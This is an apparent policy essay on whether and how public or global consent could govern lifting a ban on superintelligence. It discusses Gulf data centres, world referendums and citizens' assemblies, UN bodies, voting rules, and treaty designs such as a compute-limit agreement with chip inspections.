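The philosopher Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) makes the best-known case for including foreign residents. It compares guest workers to the metics of ancient Athens, foreigners who lived and worked in the city but could not take part in governing it. Walzer argued that people who live under a state's laws and do its work must have the chance to become citizens, because otherwise the citizens rule over them like tyrants. The usual reply is that foreign workers accept the terms when they come and can go home if they dislike them. That may be a fair answer about wages, but it is a poor one about superintelligence, because an Indian electrician would face the same danger back home in Kerala.

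Treating hosting and building as separate decisions resolves much of the puzzle. People who live in Abu Dhabi have a good claim to decide whether to accept a data centre that uses a lot of electricity and attracts Iranian missiles, and their refusal should be enough to keep it out. But their consent would cover only hosting the computers. It couldn't override Americans' refusal to let an American company build superintelligence. Neither country's voters can accept the risk on behalf of the rest of the world, and that would still be true if the computers were in Texas.

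### Councils, petitions and polls

Residents do not control even the decision to host the computers. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the 40 members of the UAE's Federal National Council, and an electoral college, which the rulers also select, elects the other half. At the last election, in 2023, the college had about 399,000 members, well under half of all citizens, and 44% of them voted. The council can discuss federal bills and propose changes, but the rulers can enact a law over its objections. The constitution also gives each emirate control of its own natural resources, so the council would have little power over a campus in Abu Dhabi.

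In Saudi Arabia the king appoints all 150 members of the Shura Council. They can propose laws and question ministers, but if they disagree with the cabinet, the king decides. Both countries also have the *majlis*, an audience where people bring complaints or requests directly to a ruler. It can work well for someone with a land dispute, but nobody has to tell the public what people asked for or why the ruler refused. Foreign workers have no representatives in either council, so neither country meets Rawls's requirement that the government consult a group to which each person belongs.

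The Saudi government does publish draft laws for comment. In April 2025 it took comments for a month on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's laws. That would make it even harder to say whose consent counts, because Saudis would live beside data centres where Saudi law did not fully apply.

People who ask for more than this take a serious risk. In 2011, 133 Emiratis petitioned for a fully elected council with real powers. The authorities soon arrested several activists, including Ahmed Mansoor, who had signed the petition. In 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his social media posts. Foreigners have even less protection. In July 2024, a UAE court gave 57 Bangladeshis long prison sentences within days of their protests against the government of Bangladesh, though the UAE's president later pardoned them.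 Protesters in China have sometimes made officials move a chemical plant, but a similar protest outside Stargate UAE would probably end in mass deportations.

Existing surveys are weak evidence of whether people in the Gulf consent to superintelligence. In an Ipsos poll published in January 2022, 76% of Saudi respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. But the poll predates ChatGPT, and Ipsos warned that its Saudi sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the UAE were using AI at the end of 2025, the highest share in the world. But Microsoft is an investor in G42, an Emirati AI company, and using a chatbot at work doesn't imply agreement to superintelligence. Arab Barometer, the main academic survey of Arab opinion, had not covered the UAE by its eighth round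 in 2023 and 2024. Any new poll would need to report citizens and foreigners separately, since foreigners whose visas depend on an employer have more reason to be careful about what they say.

### Moving the training abroad

Suppose Congress bans the training of superintelligence in the United States until the public supports it. An American company on the approved list then rents computers in Abu Dhabi through a local subsidiary, and its engineers run the training over the internet from San Francisco. The training happens outside the United States, but the people, the money and the danger are the same as before.

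Xiamen's protesters had a similar experience when the company they had defeated moved its chemical plant to Zhangzhou. Rules that apply only in one place generally have this weakness. A township in Pennsylvania can keep out a data centre but has no say over one in the Gulf, and a national ban on training in America would only force companies to do it in another country.

A ban could instead apply to American companies wherever they operate, just as American sanctions on Iran have covered their foreign subsidiaries since 2012. A company's founders might then resign and start a new firm in Abu Dhabi with Gulf money. To prevent that, the ban would also have to cover American citizens who work abroad, as the chip rules of October 2022 did. Those rules stopped Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some had to leave their jobs. But many of the best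 AI researchers are not American, so a Gulf company could still hire a strong team.

Washington could also allow chip exports only on condition that nobody uses the chips to train a superintelligence. The July rule has no such condition, though the government does regulate some uses of chips overseas, as with its November restrictions on Chinese companies. Enforcing the condition would require inspectors, or chips that could transmit data on their use. Threatening to stop further sales would be a weaker way to enforce it, because a company could finish a training run of a few months on the chips it already had.

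| Who trains in the Gulf | Ban on training in the US | Ban on US companies and their subsidiaries | Ban on using US chips for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's UAE subsidiary | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A new Gulf company with former American staff | Not covered | Not covered, unless the ban extends to US citizens abroad | Covered |
| G42, if it becomes an American company | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
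| Humain | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A Gulf company with Chinese chips | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The ban on using American chips would cover the most cases and would also bind G42 and Humain, which Emirati and Saudi citizens can't restrain. American voters could then have more control over superintelligence in Abu Dhabi than Emiratis do. A ban by the UAE would cover every case on its territory. Residents couldn't make the rulers keep to it, but Washington could demand one in exchange for chips, just as it obtained the promise to cut AI ties with China. That influence would last only as long as American chips were much better than the alternatives.

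There is no good evidence that companies went to the Gulf to escape American voters. The two governments announced the campus five months before the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the companies had ordinary reasons to go, such as money, electricity and customers. The Trump administration also isn't trying to stop them from building superintelligence at home. A company that wanted to avoid a ban would have to consider the risk from missiles and the possibility that Sheikh Tahnoun might want something in return for protecting its project.

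The incentive to move would be much stronger under a real ban, or if local opposition made large data centres hard to build in the United States. A company starting from nothing would have to wait for construction, and the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi took about a year and a half after the campus was announced. If the full gigawatt is already running when American voters refuse, the company will only need to copy its code and data.

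## Could the consent of humanity replace the consent of each nation?

A vote by the whole world would still apply to a company that moved its computers to Abu Dhabi to avoid American voters. It would also answer part of the asymmetry objection. If the ban on superintelligence lifted for every country at once, American voters could not hold back their own laboratories while leaving Chinese ones free.

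Some signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* take its demand for public buy-in to mean the consent of humanity. Anthony Aguirre complained that AI developers had never asked humanity. Another signatory wanted a global consensus because everyone would share the risks, while the benefits would go mainly to the United States and China. In this signatory's view, those two countries would then stop others from building their own superintelligence. An online petition, *We Did Not Consent*, demands a halt to AGI until humanity agrees to it, with "referendum-style processes" to find out whether people agree.

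### The all-affected principle

The idea behind these demands is that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray contrast it with the usual starting point for theories of democracy, a fixed set of citizens living in a fixed territory.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that if everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, then in principle nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. A group can't settle who belongs to it by voting, because it would first have to know who may vote. Goodin thought nationality and territory usually give a tolerable answer only because people who live together tend to affect one another. But nobody can list the people a decision affects until they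 know what the decision is, and that depends on who votes. The vote would therefore have to go to everyone any possible outcome might affect.

Few people would want Kenyans to vote on French pensions. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a sharper counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will deeply affect all of them, but none should get a vote on it.

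This objection applies less to superintelligence than to pensions or marriage, because people have a right not to be killed, whereas the rejected suitors had no right to be chosen. A narrower principle, that nobody may expose others to grave danger without their agreement, gives Kenyans a say on superintelligence and leaves the woman free to marry whom she likes.

The narrower principle is a problem for a world vote, though, because the right not to be endangered belongs to each person, and a majority can't normally give it up on a minority's behalf. If 60% of humanity approved, about 3.3 billion people might have refused. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argued that an ideal democracy could extend the vote to anyone but should still have limits on what it decides. Gambling with the lives of people who voted against the gamble might well fall outside those limits. But requiring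 unanimity would give every person on Earth a veto, including over a system that might cure the diseases other people are dying of. A world vote is a compromise between protecting each person's right and avoiding that veto, and its result is more accurately called permission than consent.

Theorists also disagree about whether everyone's vote should count equally. Angell and Huseby discuss a rule in *The All Affected Principle* that would give people more voting power the more a decision affected them. The rule would make little difference to a decision about extinction, since everyone alive would die. In a decision about jobs, it might give an office worker in Manila more votes than a farmer in Chad.

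Future generations can't vote. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that this doesn't violate the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, because people today can't affect anyone who will live several generations from now. One reason to take this odd claim seriously is that large decisions change who meets and has children, so a different decision would have produced different people. Still, many people object to extinction mainly because there would be no future generations, and no way of counting votes will account for that objection.

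### A world referendum

The most direct method would be a referendum open to the world's roughly 5.9 billion adults. No world body could run one, so each government would have to print and count the ballots on its own territory. An authoritarian government could then announce whatever result it liked. In October 2002, Iraqi officials reported that all 11,445,638 eligible voters had voted yes in a referendum on Saddam Hussein's presidency.

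Most governments would use less crude methods. Beijing could allow an honest count after months in which state media argued for one side and the police broke up the other side's meetings. China has never held a national referendum, so foreign observers would have no earlier vote to compare it with.

A government could also interfere abroad. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, in the Journal of Democracy, describes a hypothetical referendum in which AI-generated personas posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for a proposal in thousands of online forums, and the proposal passes with 58% of the vote. China's censors could probably keep most such campaigns out of China, but Brazil or Kenya would have little defense against them.

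### Polls and citizens' assemblies

A poll would be much cheaper than a referendum, and the United Nations has already commissioned large ones. For the 2024 *Peoples' Climate Vote*, the UN Development Programme and the University of Oxford surveyed more than 73,000 people in 77 countries, including China, mostly by calling randomly chosen mobile phone numbers. Pollsters could ask about superintelligence in the same way. The Chinese authorities would have less opportunity to falsify the results than in a referendum, but they could refuse to approve the questions, and respondents might worry that their calls were being monitored.

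Most of those respondents would know little about superintelligence, which is the argument for a deliberative poll. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, reports that a coalition formed at the Paris AI summit planned one for 2025 and 2026, with 10,000 people from over 100 countries. If the poll allocated places by population, about 1,700 would go to people in China.

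A citizens' assembly is smaller and lasts longer, and its members write recommendations together. The first global assembly, in 2021, was about climate change. The organisers, a group of civil society organisations, first chose 100 points on the map by lottery, using NASA data on population density (Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*). The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. A local organisation near each point recruited several candidates, and a second lottery picked one from each point, so that the 100 members roughly matched the world's population by age, sex, education and attitude to climate change.

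The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks and wrote a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate conference. Among other things, it called for countries to criminalize ecocide, meaning severe and lasting damage to ecosystems (*Global Assembly demands climate action*).

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of the assembly, found that it brought together a diverse group of people but struggled to influence the negotiations. The selection was also less random than the lottery suggests, because some local recruiters picked their own friends or colleagues when they were supposed to find people at least two degrees of separation away, such as a friend of a friend. Recruiters in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. A government that wanted to choose the members would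 only have to control the recruiting organisation, and in China every legal organisation needs the state's permission to exist.

The discussions covered a narrower range of opinion than the members held. About a third of members had said beforehand that climate change was not a global crisis, but Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the group discussions they studied. Members often treated the facilitators as teachers, and they had little chance to question the experts, whose talks were recorded. In an assembly on superintelligence, whoever chose the experts could strongly influence the result, even if the lottery for members was perfect.

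An assembly of 100 people is also too small to show reliably whether humanity's approval meets a threshold. If 60 members approved of superintelligence, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the real figure for humanity could be from 50% to 70%. And if the Chinese government secretly chose all 18 Chinese members and told them to vote yes, only 42 of the other 82 members would need to approve for the total to reach 60.

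The next global assembly, which opened in January 2026 with 105 people, is about food and climate (*Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026)). Most exercises on AI are smaller. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a collection of more than 80 exercises from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. In July the university and three non-profits proposed a "Citizens' Track" that would link local assemblies to the UN's meetings on AI. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that AI governance will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. The proposal would give citizens a hearing at the UN, but the UN itself has little power over AI.

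### What the United Nations can decide

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, has 40 experts, including two Americans and two Chinese, who serve in a personal capacity. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. They can describe the dangers of superintelligence, but their job is not to tell governments whether to ban or allow it.

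The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and ended with a summary by its two chairs (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). At the second, in New York in May 2027, the chairs are supposed to help governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Neither body can authorise or prohibit anything, and both deal only with non-military AI, so neither would cover an army's superintelligence project. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told UN News (2026) that the UN could provide a multilateral solution but asked, "will its Member States move?"

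The General Assembly could vote on whether to lift a ban. An authoritarian government would not need to falsify anything, because each government casts its country's vote. Recent votes on AI have also been divisive. The assembly approved the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence (Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*). On 25 November 2026 a UN committee passed a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over the objections of the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

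Resolutions of this kind don't bind states. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France can each veto them.

States could instead ratify a treaty, each by its own procedure. The United States would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and China would need that of the standing committee of the National People's Congress, which the Party controls. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so which states join matters more than how many. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. The treaty banning nuclear tests, by contrast, can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years after it opened for signature, it still lacks nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

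### Counting people and counting states

Suppose the world agrees to lift the ban once 60% of humanity approves. The UN projects a world population of 8.3 billion for 2026, so just under 5 billion people would have to approve, if children count in proportion to adults.

The United States has about 349 million people, or 4.2% of the world's population. If every American refused, superintelligence could still reach the approval threshold with the support of 62.6% of everyone else, even though American companies are the most likely to build it.

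China has about 1.41 billion people, or 17% of the world's population. If its government reported that they all approved, the rest of the world would need only 51.8% support. A smaller exaggeration could also change the result. If 40% of Chinese people approved but the government reported 90%, the world total would rise by 8.5 points, enough to turn a true 52% into a pass. If the Chinese government was losing the race, it could instead report that nobody approved, and everyone else would then need 72.3%.

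Counting states instead of people would make each false report matter less, since China would have one vote in 193. But the 116 smallest states make up 60% of the UN's members and have only about 6% of the world's people. Rich governments could also try to buy their votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% when it had a temporary seat on the Security Council.

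A double majority would require a proposal to pass both by number of countries and by population. This would prevent a few very populous countries, or many small ones, from deciding for everyone. The European Union uses a version of this rule for many of its laws, which need the support of at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the population.

| Rule, with a 60% threshold | If only the United States refuses | If only China refuses | If every democracy refuses |
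|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | Can pass, with up to 96% | Can pass, with up to 83% | Can pass, with up to 74% |
| One state, one vote | Can pass | Can pass | Fails, with at most 51% |
| Double majority | Can pass | Can pass | Fails on the count of states |

The last column uses the classification in the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the University of Gothenburg. The report counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 (Madhyamam's *India remains electoral autocracy, falls to 105 on Liberal Democracy Index*). Autocracies had 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, up from 50% in 2005. One person, one vote is the only one of the three rules under which the democracies together could not block approval, even though it sounds the most democratic. If autocratic governments reported average support of just over 81%, the proposal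 would pass without any votes from democracies.

No rule in the table gives the United States or China a veto, and either government seems unlikely to accept a system in which it could be outvoted on this subject. Adding vetoes would make agreement easier but would again require the consent of individual nations, at least those two.

### How much of the world can't be counted?

V-Dem's 74% figure exaggerates the difficulty. About 3.8 billion of those 6 billion people live in what V-Dem calls electoral autocracies, where parties compete in elections that are not fully free or fair. These include India, where voters took away the ruling party's parliamentary majority in 2024. If India is not counted as an autocracy, the share falls to about 56%. V-Dem also classifies Indonesia and Pakistan as electoral autocracies, and pollsters can work in both.

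That leaves about 2.2 billion people in closed autocracies, which don't hold meaningful elections for national leaders. Nearly two-thirds of them live in China. Even at the world level, then, hidden opinion remains largely a problem in China, whose government's figures would also count towards a decision for everyone else.

One reply is that governments' interests are similar enough that nobody needs an exact count. The former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that could end its sovereignty and kill its people, so all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition. This is a good argument for starting a ban without a world vote, but a much weaker one for ending it that way. Once scientists agreed that superintelligence could be controlled, governments would start to disagree about who should control it.

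In his foreword to the evaluation of the 2021 assembly, the political theorist John Dryzek says that people should compare such experiments with the poor existing alternatives as well as with an ideal. A few companies and two governments are now making the decision on superintelligence. Even a flawed poll of 77 countries would give them some idea of what the roughly 95% of humanity outside the United States thinks of American plans, and a large majority against those plans would be embarrassing to ignore. The poll would be less suitable as permission to proceed, since a government or company that wanted to go ahead would have an incentive to overlook its flaws.

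A stricter rule would count people as refusing unless someone independent of their government had asked them. Beijing would then gain nothing by falsely reporting support, and a Chinese government that wanted to build superintelligence would have a reason to let foreign pollsters in. But if China's whole population counted as refusing, approval would need 72% of the rest of the world, and if the populations of all closed autocracies did, it would need about 82% of the remainder. In the United States, Bryson Gillette classed only 16% as bought in. An authoritarian government that wanted to keep the ban could also add its whole population to the opposition by keeping independent pollsters out.

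## How could the condition be written to bind both kinds of state?

If governments won't accept a world vote, they could write a rule that leaves the decision with individual states. Its wording would determine who could block superintelligence and what inspectors would have to check. Here are five possible clauses, with a short name for each:

- Separate consent: No country may build superintelligence until its own people strongly support it.
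- Two standards: A democracy may build superintelligence only with its people's strong support, while any other country needs only its government's agreement.
- Joint consent: No country may build superintelligence until every party to this treaty agrees, and each democracy must put its agreement to its legislature or its voters for ratification.
- Conditional pause: A democracy will not build superintelligence without its people's strong support, unless it catches a rival building it.
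- Hardware limit: Nobody may train an AI system with more than a set amount of computing, whatever any public thinks.

| Clause | Who can block | What outsiders must verify | How it fails | Does the asymmetry objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate consent | Voters in democracies, the leadership elsewhere | Public support in every country that wants to build | A government reports support that doesn't exist | Yes |
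| Two standards | Voters in democracies, the leadership elsewhere | Which countries are democracies | An authoritarian government approves its own project | Yes, by design |
| Joint consent | Every party | That nobody builds before all agree | Secret building, withdrawal or permanent deadlock | Only if a rival can cheat or leave |
| Conditional pause | Voters, until a rival starts building | That the rival isn't building | A false alarm or a late discovery | Only if detection is slow |
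| Hardware limit | Governments that control the chips | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Hidden chips or more efficient training | Hardly, but no public has a say |

### Consent country by country

Requiring each country's public to consent separately would leave the Chinese government to announce that its own people were in favour, and a company that lost a vote at home could move its training to a country that had consented. It still sounds like the fairest option, because every country would face the same requirement.

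The clause would have another weakness even if every country were a democracy, because only one public has to approve for everyone to face the danger. Suppose ten countries can build superintelligence, and each independently has a 20% chance of approving it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 89%. When many parties can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for the rest, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 article.

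With a two-standard clause, the treaty's drafters would at least be honest about China, and nobody would have to measure Chinese opinion. But an authoritarian government that wants to build superintelligence has already agreed to it, so the clause would not constrain that government. The treaty would also need an official list of democracies. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, and it is hard to imagine an Indian government signing a treaty that did the same.

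### One decision for every country

Under joint consent, the ban would stay in place until every party had ratified a second agreement to lift it, so an American refusal would hold back Chinese developers as well as American ones. A government that fears being left behind has much less to lose by waiting if its rival has to wait too.

Ratification is only a rough substitute for public support. In the United States a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could keep the ban in place, and the 34 from the least populous states represent about 7% of Americans. The Senate could also vote to lift the ban when most voters wanted to keep it. A referendum would be closer to the buy-in condition. The American constitution does not provide for a national one, but Congress could hold an advisory referendum and promise to respect the result.

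Chinese citizens would still have no vote, but other people's votes would give them some protection. If Americans refused, no Chinese laboratory could legally build superintelligence either. The Chinese government would also have a veto, and might use it for other purposes. If China had fallen far behind, its leaders could refuse indefinitely, or demand chips or trade concessions in return for agreeing.

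A party could also leave. In 2019 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty on six months' notice, without a vote in Congress, after accusing Russia of breaking it. A president who wanted superintelligence could bypass American voters in the same way. Congress can make this harder, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval, but no one could impose a similar law on Beijing.

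### A pause that ends if a rival builds

A democracy could adopt a conditional pause without waiting for China to sign anything. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 had a similar clause. It limited British, French and American battleships to 35,000 tons, but allowed the three countries to build larger ones if a country outside the treaty did. Japan had refused to join, and when the three governments asked early in 1938 whether it was building larger ships, it would not say. They raised the limit to 45,000 tons that June. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

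The three governments guessed correctly, and they acted on Japan's refusal to answer instead of waiting for proof. A pause on superintelligence could likewise end if a rival turned inspectors away. A refusal would be easier to establish than what was happening inside a locked data centre.

False alarms are a bigger worry with superintelligence than with battleships. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of secretly building superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real projects and raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about half of their alarms would be real. Even if the rival never cheated, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A president who wanted to build would also have a reason to exaggerate weak evidence, as the American and British governments did over Iraq's weapons in 2002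 and 2003.

Discovering cheating late is just as serious. If a secret Chinese project needed 12 months, and American developers needed 4 months to restart and finish first, the agencies would have to find the project within 8 months. The drafters should also make sure that a rival's cheating doesn't cancel the safety condition along with the buy-in condition. Otherwise, two countries would be building something that scientists considered unsafe.

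### A published design for a hardware limit

The most detailed design for a prohibition comes from MIRI, a non-profit that wants to stop superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and include a full draft treaty in an appendix. They think a deal between the two countries alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so they want nearly every state to join.

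The main limits are on training, measured by the total number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP):

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Under 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

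Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access, because chips that can reliably report their own use don't exist yet.

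A rough calculation shows why the cut-off is so low and the access continuous. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak. Sixteen of them at half that speed would take about two weeks to reach 10²² calculations and four years to reach 10²⁴. The first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus could run about 100,000 chips. Even if these were no faster than H100s, they could reach 10²⁴ in under six hours, and an inspector who visited once a month would miss it.

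A limit on computing also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the results of a prohibited run after a little over four years, using less than 10²² FLOP and without needing approval. They would therefore also ban some research into better training methods, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

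Their plan was designed to stop training before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once AI can do that work, they say, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be more intrusive than controlling training alone. If Dario Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, the world may be close to needing these stricter controls.

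The paper quotes both conditions of the October 2025 statement, including public buy-in, and presents the treaty as a way to put the statement's prohibition into practice. But public support is not among its suggested conditions for lifting the ban, which include years of success in AI safety research, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would decide whether to lift the ban. This resembles joint consent, except that democracies would not have to ratify the decision.

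A hardware limit can therefore restrain both countries, but somebody still has to decide when it ends. It would work best as a way to enforce joint consent. Without a treaty, the United States could impose part of the limit on China by refusing to sell it chips, but that would not restrain American companies or stop China from making its own chips.

### Computers are easier to check than opinions

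Verifying that a country isn't training a superintelligence is probably easier than verifying that its people consent to one, even though inspectors can't search everywhere. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. If factories have shipped a million chips and inspectors have found 970,000, they know that 30,000 are missing and can work out what those chips could do. Pollsters have no comparable record to check people's answers against, and estimates of how far Chinese people overstate their support for the government range from nothing to 29 percentage points.

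Foreign governments can also gather some of the evidence without permission. Satellite images can show a new power station or cooling plant, and customs records can reveal an unusual order for parts. Foreign pollsters in China, by contrast, need official approval for their questions.

China could admit inspectors to its data centres without changing how the Party governs. But to show that its people consented, it would have to let newspapers print criticism, let opponents organise, and leave both alone long enough for people to believe that it was safe to speak. Even if the government allowed this only for debate about superintelligence, it would find it hard to stop people from using the same freedoms to discuss everything else. Inspectors would also have to check for consent repeatedly, because people can change their minds.

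Counting chips is still far from foolproof. Thirty thousand missing chips, each half as fast as an H100, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day, so a 3% error in the count could hide a serious violation. A superintelligence would probably take much more computing than that, but nobody knows how much.

The ban on research would be harder to verify than the limit on training, for much the same reason that consent is hard to verify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would check on them through interviews, informants and intelligence work. A Chinese researcher who told a foreign interviewer about a secret project would be in more danger than someone who told a pollster they disliked Xi Jinping.

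### Would the rules work inside China?

Foreign inspectors could not watch every company, so a treaty would depend partly on Chinese officials. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI for a 20-year ban on superintelligence, calls for national regulators who are independent of politicians. China has no such regulators. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Regulators with that much power could shut down an AI laboratory overnight, but they would also leave it alone if the leadership told them to.

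Local officials might protect a laboratory for the investment and prestige it would bring their city, even if Beijing wanted to close it. During the national campaign against air pollution, some local governments under-reported their emissions. In 2016 environment officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into monitoring equipment to make the air seem cleaner. The central government eventually sent its own inspection teams to the provinces. Companies could also cheat, for example by splitting a training run into parts that each fell below the threshold and then combining the results.

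All these problems would be easier to solve if China's leaders sincerely wanted the ban. They can send central inspectors, and the Party has committees inside many technology companies. An American president might have more trouble, since an American company could challenge the ban in court.

It would be much worse if the leadership itself decided to cheat, as the Soviet leadership did over biological weapons. China now has reasons to stay on good terms with countries that make better chips, but those reasons will weaken as its own chips improve. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already visit some Chinese nuclear sites, though China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which sites to offer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1997, goes further by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but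 no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. A similar right would do little to reassure Americans about a data centre in Guizhou if governments were afraid to use it.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse some of the treaty's powers, such as tracking researchers. They answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer for the world as a whole, though the treaty would probably burden Chinese researchers more than American ones, who can take their government to court.

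### What governments have agreed so far

Diplomacy is far from securing any of the five clauses. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, where Trump said he wanted to leave the subject of AI guardrails "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Even so, by the end of the week the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

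According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both official texts say that the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The American text calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", but that is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. If the governments settle that, a rival could use the channel during a conditional pause to explain a suspicious data centre before the pause ended. However, Trump was not offering a pause. The day after the announcement, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

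Trump sounded more willing after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). In the Chinese embassy's account, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but the account contains no specific new rules (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026).

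The clearest result was on weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes beyond Xi's agreement with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only control of nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. The agreement also leaves both countries free to build superintelligence, as long as humans stay involved in military decisions.

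None of these announcements mentions public consent, and neither do the earlier Chinese statements that MIRI collected as signs that Beijing might cooperate. The statement closest to a ban is from 2023, when China's ambassador to the United Nations said that mankind should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" but did not say who would press it.

Britain's plan pays somewhat more attention to the public. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

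- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

If China followed the disclosure rule, its people would learn much more about accidents in Chinese laboratories than they do now. But the compact would inform and reassure the public without requiring its permission. It also includes no ban on superintelligence that a public could decide to keep.

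Some governments may not accept even this. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, so the final text will probably leave out "elected".
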